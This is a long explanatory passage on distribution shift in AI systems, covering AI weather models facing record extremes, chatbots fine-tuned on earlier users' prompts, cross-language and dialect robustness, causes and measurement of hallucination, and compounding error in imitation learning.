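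Both AI models still underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while the IFS ensemble's average error was below 10%. The AI models' developers had trained them on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, and then fine-tuned them on HRES analyses, which have stronger winds. Even after fine-tuning, the predicted winds and pressures were closer to ERA5 than to the HRES analyses. Some of the error may therefore come from the weak winds in ERA5 rather than from extrapolation. The evidence is only suggestive, because Chalumeau and colleagues did not compare the same model on the same storms before and after fine-tuning.

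The predicted storms otherwise looked realistic. Stronger winds accompanied lower pressure almost as closely as in the HRES analyses, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in the analyses.

### Whether the findings conflict

Sun and colleagues found that an AI model could not forecast storms stronger than those in its training data, while Wessel and colleagues found AI models ahead on record-breaking heat. Both can be right, because a local record may resemble events elsewhere in the training data. A record temperature in London would be ordinary on a summer afternoon in parts of Spain. Wessel and colleagues also defined records by month and hour, so a record for a January night in one place might be normal there in April. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones in all regions from the training data, which left the model nothing similar to learn from.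 When they kept strong storms from another ocean, the forecasts improved greatly. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast forecast the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well. The model may also have learned from similar rain in other regions.

Chalumeau and colleagues' results are also consistent with Sun and colleagues'. The models that forecast the storms of 2025 well had trained on many strong cyclones, so their good forecasts do not show that a model can extrapolate to a kind of storm absent from its training data.

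Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Wessel and colleagues, because both groups studied local records and measured them against the same years of ERA5. If transfer from other places worked perfectly, the AI models' errors should not have grown with the size of the record. Averaging probably accounts for part of this, and transfer may be only partial, as it was between oceans. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble because the ensembles learn from the same history. For heat, Wessel and colleagues' newer results are evidence against any disadvantage relative to the IFS ensemble, but Wessel and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out limits to extrapolation. They did not test cold or wind, for which Zhang and colleagues' results are still the broadest evidence. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and also found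 physics-based models ahead on record-breaking events, though they describe that evidence as narrow.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a possible exception to Sun and colleagues' result. StormGen, a rainfall model that generates storms instead of forecasting them, was trained without 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, but still produced storms beyond the boundary used for the exclusion. However, the researchers had instructed it to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to work out from the current weather that one is coming. They had also excluded storms based on extreme combinations of duration and intensity, so the training data may have contained storms that were as long or as intense as some of the excluded ones, but not both.

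Wessel and colleagues suggest more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data. Retraining an ensemble model such as WeatherNext2 without strong cyclones would show whether a loss that preserves unlikely outcomes also helps it forecast storms unlike any in its training data. Until such experiments are done, a good record on local heat extremes is weak evidence that an AI model would forecast an unprecedented cyclone.

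## Language models meeting prompts from new users

A chatbot's inputs depend on who uses it and what they want, and both can change within months. Developers often fine-tune a language model (train it further on a narrower dataset) on earlier users' prompts paired with good answers. P then covers the earlier users' prompts, and Q covers the prompts that arrive after release.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this kind of mismatch in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using real prompts from a public collection that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildChat*. Between April 2023 and May 2024, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their conversations, and gathered about a million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses. Nobody needed an account, so researchers treat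 each address as one user.

### 192 pairs of training and test prompts

Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 different opening prompts that a classifier had labelled as English, each with the chatbot's first answer. They split them in three ways:

- By time, into 12 periods of equal size that they call months. A model trained on prompts up to one month and answered prompts from a later one (64 settings).
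- By user group, into eight groups based on how early a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day. A model trained on one group and answered prompts from another (56 settings).
- By location, into nine cities, states and regions, including Paris, Tokyo and California. A model trained on one place and answered prompts from another (72 settings).

This gave 27 training sets of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts each. Fine-tuning three base models on each set produced 81 models. The base models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, with about 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training).

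In every setting, the model was compared with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts like those in the test. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and another language model, GPT-4o, chose the better answer or declared a tie.

### Measuring overlap with MAUVE

The study used MAUVE, a score for the overlap between two collections of text, to measure how far the prompts had shifted. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed it to compare machine-written text with human writing. A language model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. An algorithm then groups the embeddings from both collections into clusters. The share of each collection's texts that falls in each cluster gives two distributions, P and Q, one for each collection.

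A standard way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P|Q) = Σ P(j) · ln(P(j) / Q(j))

where j runs over the clusters. It is infinite if some cluster contains texts from P but none from Q. MAUVE avoids this by comparing both distributions with a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1. Each λ gives a point with the coordinates

exp(−c · KL(Q|R)) and exp(−c · KL(P|R))

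where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. It equals 1 if P and Q are identical.

Suppose there are only two clusters, requests for fiction and requests for code. Fiction makes up 75% of the earlier prompts and 25% of the later ones. At λ = ½, the mixture is half fiction and half code, and both divergences are 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.13. With c = 5, this gives the point (0.52, 0.52), and the area under the whole curve is about 0.56. If all the earlier prompts asked for fiction and all the later ones for code, the area would be 1/252 with c = 5 but ½ with c = 1. A MAUVE score should therefore be compared with a reference value, not read as the percentage of prompts that two collections share. Seegmiller and Preum found an average score of 0.96 for random pairs of samples from WildChat.

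The average was 0.54 between training prompts and those from later months, 0.61 between user groups and 0.05 between locations.

### What changed in the prompts

MAUVE does not show what kind of difference lowered the score, so Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts, chosen to highlight the contrasts. Later prompts tended to be longer and give more formatting instructions. One example from month 9 asks the chatbot to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring chat logs, reports a distinct cluster of such requests in WildChat. The spread of one popular template may therefore explain part of the shift over time.

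The example prompts from different locations raise doubts about what that split measures. One of the supposedly English prompts from Paris is in French. Both examples of typical prompts from Pennsylvania ask for a script about American college sports, and two examples from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. A few busy users may have written much of a region's data. If so, the very low score of 0.05 would partly reflect their personal habits.

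Prompts may also change over time because the chatbot's users change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Over six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of all tasks, but individual users hardly changed their habits. Most of the decline came from newcomers who used the chatbot differently. The paper also found that WildChat's users resembled the most active Copilot users more than the occasional ones. A developer who fine-tunes a model on WildChat for the general public therefore starts with a mismatch.

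### What a loss rate of 73% means

Seegmiller and Preum report a "73% average loss", which means that the models lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons with their oracles, not that their answers became 73% worse. If a judge scored every oracle answer 8.1 out of 10 and every answer from the other model 8.0, the loss rate would be 100%. The study did not score answers individually, so it cannot show how much quality fell.

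In one example, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on months 0 to 3 answered prompts from month 7. It lost 53% of the comparisons with an oracle trained on months 0 to 7, tied 15% and won 30%. With 100 prompts, the sampling error on the 53% is about ±10 points. The averages over all three base models were:

| Test prompts from | MAUVE | Lost | Tied | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later month | 0.54 | 44% | 16% | 37% |
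| Another user group | 0.61 | 87% | 9% | 2% |
| Another location | 0.05 | 88% | 9% | 1% |

(The rows add up to slightly less than 100%, perhaps because the judge sometimes gave no usable verdict. The paper's text also gives the figure for user groups as 88%.)

The effect of time is modest. The models lost about 54% of the comparisons with the oracle that were not ties, compared with the 50% expected if they were equally good. For user groups and locations, the oracle won nearly every comparison that was not a tie.

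### Why overlap did not predict the losses

Within each way of splitting the data, models often lost more comparisons when the training and test prompts overlapped less. As the gap between training and test months grew, the MAUVE score fell and the loss rate rose. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two locations, with a MAUVE score of 0.54. The model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts, compared with the average of 88%.

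But the average MAUVE score between months was also 0.54, and the loss rate there was only 44%. User groups overlapped the most, yet their loss rate was 87%. A developer could not have predicted these losses from MAUVE alone.

The choice of oracle probably explains much of the difference. In the month 7 example, the oracle trained on a random sample from eight equal periods, so only about an eighth of its data came from month 7. About half came from months 0 to 3, as did all the data for the model it was compared with. For a user group, all of the oracle's data came from that group, and some probably came from the same people who wrote the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact repeats, but heavy users often send one template with small changes, so the oracle may have trained on nearly the same request, with an answer to copy. Training on such similar requests would help a company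 whose customers keep sending them, but it would exaggerate how badly a model handles new users.

The answers in WildChat changed over time as well. Zhao and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for lack of money, and from January 2024 GPT-4 handled more conversations than GPT-3.5. An oracle with later training data may have learned from better answers, so part of its advantage may not come from the prompts. This does not explain the results for user groups or locations, because the study tested every pair in both directions. A model that had learned from better answers should have won on the other group's prompts too, but the model trained on the group being tested almost always won.

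Model size made little difference to the loss rate. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 45% of comparisons across months and 89% across user groups, and the 7-billion-parameter one lost 44% and 88%. Each model was compared with an oracle of its own size, so a larger model may still give new users better answers than a smaller one.

### From small fine-tuned models to frontier assistants

The limits Seegmiller and Preum list include the known weaknesses of language models as judges and the scarcity of public prompts with dates and user information. They also did not test training sets that deliberately mix several distributions, because the experiments already took about 1,200 hours of computing on a single processor.

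Mixing matters a great deal for frontier assistants, whose developers train them on far more varied data than the prompts of one city. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered every group of WildChat users, and the study assumes their answers are good enough to train on. Its loss rates are weak evidence about a general assistant, but they apply more directly to a small model that a company fine-tunes on its first customers' requests, for example in customer service. Researchers have tested larger models mostly by keeping the task the same and changing the language, dialect or wording.

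### Other languages

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated tasks for AI agents from English into ten languages. The agents used simulated apps such as email and a calendar, and a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. All seven agents did worse in the other languages than in English. The average drop was 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4 for a smaller Qwen model. Larger Qwen models did not have smaller drops.

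Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the drop to the agents, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to the automatic checker. If the same split applied to Gemini, its own errors would account for about 5 of the 8.8 points it lost. Some of the most serious errors came from differences in grammar. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian often leave out the articles and plural endings that show how many items an English request covers, so agents sometimes changed more than the user wanted.

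Translation can also distort simpler tests. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 initially appeared to lose 17.6% of its performance in French, a widely used language. Other models also did poorly in French and well in Russian, which suggests a problem with the test more than with any one model. The paper concludes that translation errors and details of the evaluation skew such results.

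For languages with very little written text, the gaps are too large to be explained by a few bad translations. In *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% in English and 32% in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria. GPT-5.4 scored 28% in Ekpeye. The cause may be missing knowledge of the language rather than unfamiliar phrasing. The drop is not always this large for less common languages. On one task in *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in languages with little training data, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, did much worse.

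Performance gaps between languages can also depend on the difficulty of the task. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested models on algorithmic problems in seven languages and found nearly perfect scores in every language on easy problems. Gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty, and the largest were in Tamil and Telugu. A developer who tests a model in a new language with easy questions could miss these gaps.

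### Dialects and rewording

The evidence on dialects comes mostly from smaller or older models. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took exam questions that models had answered correctly in standard English and rewrote them in other dialects. Accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points for Singaporean and African American English. Part of this drop would occur with any rewording, because the selected questions include lucky guesses that a model may not repeat. Accuracy fell less on the full set of questions, where this problem does not arise.

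*DialectLLM* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 and other models had trouble identifying and writing dialects of English. Failing to recognise a dialect does not mean that a model cannot reliably understand its speakers, though the paper argues otherwise, since a person can understand a Canadian without guessing where the speaker comes from. A better test is whether a model's answers get worse when prompts are written in a dialect. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models reasoned less well on questions in African American English.

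Rewording within standard English seems to matter less than early tests suggested. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) measured drops of 6 to 10 points in two models with 7 billion parameters. But Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) found that rigid scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity, because it rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. They put the same questions to seven models in 12 prompt formats. With the usual automatic scoring, one model's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the meaning of the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

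Results can change for individual users even when the average is stable. Human annotators in the same study checked 50 questions from each of six tests, and all 12 formats led to the same verdict for only 73% of the questions.

In newer models, the effect of rewording a prompt depends on the task. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts about difficult decisions and found no reliable change in the choices of four models, though it does not claim that this holds for every rewording. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of answers to an open-ended request. Over six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. Some of that variation is chance, because there were only ten answers per new wording. A less novel answer may also suit the user just as well.

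## Language models asked about unfamiliar facts and problems

A question can be worded like those in the training data but ask for a fact that the data did not contain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

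### Why a false answer reads like a true one

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over all possible tokens, so it always produces something. It learns the form of an answer from a huge number of examples, since a question about a birthday is nearly always followed by a date. But a particular person's birthday may appear in only one training document or in none. Without that document, the model still puts most of its probability on dates but spreads it over many of them. The reader sees only the date it picked, in the same format and tone it would use for a well-known date such as Einstein's birthday.

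A question about an unfamiliar fact can be worded like the questions in a language model's training data, so that only the fact is out-of-distribution. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" cannot reject a fox. A language model can answer "I don't know", but it will do so only if its training has made that answer likely in that context.

When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title that was believable for a computer scientist but wrong. Disagreement between repeated answers is a useful warning that they may be wrong, and someone who sees only one answer doesn't get it. Detection methods such as semantic entropy rely on this disagreement.

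### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by people or other models. These answers may contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining, its first and largest round of training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on such facts affects PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They used short questions about people, places and works, such as "Where is Paris located?"

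They first established which facts the model had already learned. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, then collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered facts outside these sets, so a right answer had to come from pretraining.

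The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did little harm, and removing them from the data barely changed the result. After 50 passes, when the model had learned every example, the damage was large:

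| Facts used for fine-tuning | Test accuracy at the best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy after 50 passes on facts the original model always got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right before fine-tuning | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Right with some prompts only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The last figure is the most striking. The model had reliably answered those questions before fine-tuning, and it got almost half of them wrong afterwards. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the pattern with a fitted line,

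accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · k − 8.3 · u

where k and u are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the fine-tuning set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should cost 0.5 × 8.3 ≈ 4 points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its earlier knowledge does not support. The harm spread to kinds of question absent from fine-tuning, which supports this view. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at naming the founders of companies. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests a more specific mechanism, in which newly learned names become more likely even in unrelated contexts. Both explanations could be true. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and only on short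 answers.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answer to every unknown fine-tuning question with "I don't know". They report the share of test questions that the model then answered and its accuracy on those. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions in each category, for the set that was half unknown:

| Fine-tuning answers to unknown questions | Right | False | "I don't know" |
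|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer, best stopping point | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know", best stopping point | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| The true answer, 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

When training was stopped at the best point, relabelling reduced false answers by about 35 per 100 questions and correct answers by 7. It also made long training much less harmful.

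Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. When a model cannot learn the answers to unfamiliar questions, it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of response such questions usually get. Its best "blind guess" is the one distribution of responses, G, that minimises

Σ L(G, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples and sᵢ is the response to example i. With the usual loss, −ln of the probability given to the right response, G is simply the frequency of each response. Kang and colleagues expected models to fall back on G for unfamiliar questions after training too.

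To check, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version, the answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. Assigning equal probability to B and C gives an average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on these questions, compared with ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for assigning equal probability to all four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C. When the answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning questions were spread evenly over the four letters, the predictions moved towards an even spread.

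A model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. Another model, fine-tuned with just as many "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, gave the answer equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. To choose the labels, a developer therefore has to know which facts the model lacks, and labels made for one model may not suit another.

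Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it the right ones, produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so an answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average. If abstaining scores −3, guessing is never worse. If abstaining scores 0, answering is better only when p is above 0.6. Models trained with the penalty for abstaining guessed randomly on unfamiliar questions, while models trained without it abstained.

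Long answers are harder because a biography may mix known and unknown details, and checking each one is slow. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers, but it can also lack the facts. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 gave unfamiliar claims scores that were much too high. They trained another on answers from Llama 2 itself, whose statements about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so it learned to give such statements low scores. The share of true facts in generated biographies was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with the GPT-3.5-based scores and 64% with the Llama 2-based scores. For plot summaries, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. The gain came mainly from leaving out false details. The ordinary model invented a yellow dog and its owner when asked about an obscure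 puppet show, while the model trained with the Llama 2-based scores gave a single vague sentence.

### False answers without any mismatch

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models would sometimes hallucinate about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if every training document were correct and users asked exactly the questions that the documents cover. Their argument extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not allow for prompts or for "I don't know" as an answer.

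Suppose the pretraining text contains 100 million correct statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. If one statement were removed at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text did not mention that person's birthday. Similarly, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of concerning a person whose birthday has not yet appeared. (Alan Turing used this reasoning to estimate how much of a distribution a sample has missed.) The training text gives no evidence for any particular date for such a person, and a date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that reproduces the distribution of its training text should therefore get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

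The exact result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. In the example this gives 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or 18% − δ. With only a million statements the third term grows to 12%, and the guarantee shrinks to about 8% − δ.

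Comparing generation with classification gives the same figure. A classifier has to label birthday statements, half of them true and half giving a random wrong date. For people missing from the training text, it cannot tell the true date from the other 364. If statements about these people make up 20% of the true half and the classifier rejects them all, it is wrong on 10% of the mixture. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classification error, which here is 20%.

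A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would have a large δ because it would be badly calibrated as a model of its training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, so the result applies to models that have had only pretraining. Later training could in principle remove the false answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because of how developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

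Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence target t, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, and one with a 95% chance scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. When Kang and colleagues used rewards that did not penalize abstaining, equivalent to a target of 0.6, their models learned to abstain. Changing public benchmarks might have a similar effect on commercial models, but that depends on how developers respond, which Kalai and colleagues did not test.

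### Which errors each account explains

The singleton argument explains why a model gives false answers about rare facts before any fine-tuning, but not why Gekhman and colleagues' model lost facts it had reliably produced, or why Kang and colleagues' models drifted towards B and C. Those results depend on a mismatch between the facts in the fine-tuning data and the facts the model already had.

Deployment can add a further mismatch. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the source text belong to people the model has not seen, but 40% of the birthdays users ask about do. The expected share of false answers then doubles from 20%, which would occur without any mismatch, to 40%, and the increase comes from covariate shift.

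Other errors have little to do with missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error mainly to V3 being a poor model for the task, partly because it receives words in multi-letter pieces. They list distribution shift as another cause of error, as when a model is asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, along with falsehoods copied from the training text.

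### Rates of false answers in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests language models with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Scores range from −100 to 100. In November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

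The top scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis later ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 33. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Easier questions cannot explain the rise, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. This lowers most models' scores.

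Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. Leading models differ widely on this measure. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it gets about 22% of questions wrong and abstains or answers partly on about 10%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about two in three. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its net score implies about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% abstentions or partial answers.

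Carbon is the better of the two if a false answer does more than roughly half as much harm as a right answer does good, and the other is better if it does less.

A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model is good. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score, so it must get fewer than half the questions right. In an earlier ranking from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, but this very small model presumably declined to answer almost everything. Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic reports that on factual questions without access to documents, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. All these rates come from questions chosen to be hard, so they are a poor guide to how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

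### Retrieving documents

In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages and places them before the question in the model's input, so that the model can take the birthday from the text instead of recalling it. This directly remedies missing facts and concept drift such as Messi's transfer. Kalai and colleagues cite studies from 2020 to 2025 in which retrieval reduced hallucination.

They also point out that search has limits. When a search finds nothing useful, training under ordinary grading still rewards a model for guessing. Retrieved documents also don't help a model count letters.

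Retrieved text can do harm if developers use it in fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model became less factual after training on answers written by a retrieval-assisted model. Those answers probably contained facts the trained model didn't know, like the unknown facts in their own study. It therefore seems safer to supply new facts in the prompt than to fine-tune a model to imitate answers that contain them.

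### Step-by-step reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Models can also encounter unfamiliar problems, which require a method more than a fact. Many models now write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this technique works on problems that differ from the training data. Outsiders don't know exactly what data commercial models were trained on, so the researchers trained their own small models from scratch on artificial puzzles.

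Each puzzle applies a sequence of operations to a string of letters. One operation, "rotate", replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other, "move", puts the first letter at the end. Rotating APPLE gives NCCYR, and moving then gives CCYRN. The model has to write both the intermediate string and the final one.

The models got both the steps and the answer right on every puzzle whose pair of operations was in the training data. When they were trained on rotate–rotate, rotate–move and move–rotate and tested on move–move, they got 0.01% of the puzzles right, with correct written steps but wrong final answers. Models trained only on rotate–move and tested on move–rotate got all the final answers right but all the steps wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model could write the steps in the order it had learned and still reach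 the right string. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps were correct, and correct steps do not guarantee a correct answer.

Changes in length also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained on puzzles with a fixed number of steps failed when that number changed. Zhao and colleagues also varied the format of the question by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. Insertions hurt performance most. Unsurprisingly, changes to the letters or operations, which alter the problem itself, had a larger effect than changes to the surrounding instructions.

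Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning may be a mirage produced by patterns in the training data. This conclusion is fair for their small models, but there are several objections to applying it to large ones.

Some of the tests were impossible to pass because they used an operation the model had never seen. For example, a model trained only on rotate–rotate scored 0% when the test included "move". The move–move test is fairer because the model had practised both operations. Still, a model trained on only three combinations has little need to learn a general rule, whereas large models train on an enormous variety of problems. The 0.01% score also makes the failures look more complete than they were, since one wrong letter makes a whole answer count as wrong.

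The models could generally handle the unseen operations once examples of them made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. This fits the view that models need to have seen something similar, but it also means that a model with broad training data may be missing few of the operations it needs.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning on the puzzles. This shows that size alone does not help when the training data stay narrow. However, developers of larger models usually widen the data too. Fine-tuning a broadly trained model on one kind of puzzle may also narrow what it does.

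Their mathematical result does not settle the matter either. It only sets an upper limit on the error in deployment, as did the older theory that Miller and colleagues' image classifiers did not fit. The limit is the training error plus 2B · Δ and a small sampling term, where B is the largest possible loss and Δ is a distance between the two distributions that ranges from 0 to 1. If each wrong answer counts as 1, any Δ above 0.5 allows an error of 100%. A model that had learned the general rule would also stay within that limit.

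Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that letter puzzles lack the richness of natural language and that they cannot measure Δ for commercial models. They suspect that similar failures in such models would be harder to notice and would vary by task.

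## Models that take their own outputs as inputs

Some models' outputs affect their later inputs. A driving program's steering changes what its camera records next, a language model's first sentence becomes part of the input for its second, and an AI weather model forecasting several days ahead takes its own earlier predictions as input. An image classifier, by contrast, has no effect on the next photograph it receives. Developers often train models whose outputs affect their inputs on sequences from another source, such as a human driver or the writers of web pages. P then covers the situations that arose in those sequences, and Q covers the situations that the model's own outputs lead to. P and Q can differ even if the road, the car and the task stay the same.

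### A driver that copies an expert

Imitation learning trains a model to act as an expert would. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the developer records what the expert saw and did, and trains the model to predict the action from the observation.

Suppose the expert is a careful driver who stays in the middle of the lane. The recordings contain thousands of pictures from the middle of the lane and hardly any from a car partly off the road. If the model steers slightly wrong, the car drifts to the right. The next picture is a little unlike the training pictures, so the model steers less accurately and the car drifts further. Researchers call this compounding error. A test on held-out recordings would not reveal it, because every picture in them comes from the expert's driving.

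### How fast mistakes can add up

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that a model's total penalty can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 if the car is off the road). On the expert's recordings, the model picks a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the steps.

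Until its first mistake the model has done exactly what the expert would have done, so its inputs still come from P. The chance that the first mistake falls on step t is therefore at most εₜ, the model's error rate at that step of the recordings. After the mistake there is no guarantee about the inputs, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. The expected extra cost is then at most

Σ εₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ εₜ = εT²

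because no mistake can spoil more than T steps and the error rates add up to εT.

The bound is lower if the driver can recover from a mistake. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and they measure ε on the model's own driving instead of the expert's. If the model drives the first t steps instead of the first t − 1 before the expert takes over, only who acts at step t changes. The expected cost therefore changes by at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step. Adding up these differences over all T steps gives a bound of uεT.

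For ε = 0.01 and T = 100 the results are:

| Case | Expected extra cost over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| General bound, εT² | 100 |
| Same error rate at every step, no recovery | 37 |
| Recovery possible, u = 5 | at most 5 |
| Recovery possible, u = 1 | at most 1 |

The general bound is useless here, since the total loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway. The second row is an exact calculation. The chance of having made at least one mistake by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding these chances over all 100 steps gives about 37. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) whose formula gives about 29. The formula fits a case in which a mistake makes all later outputs wrong until another mistake happens to make them right again.

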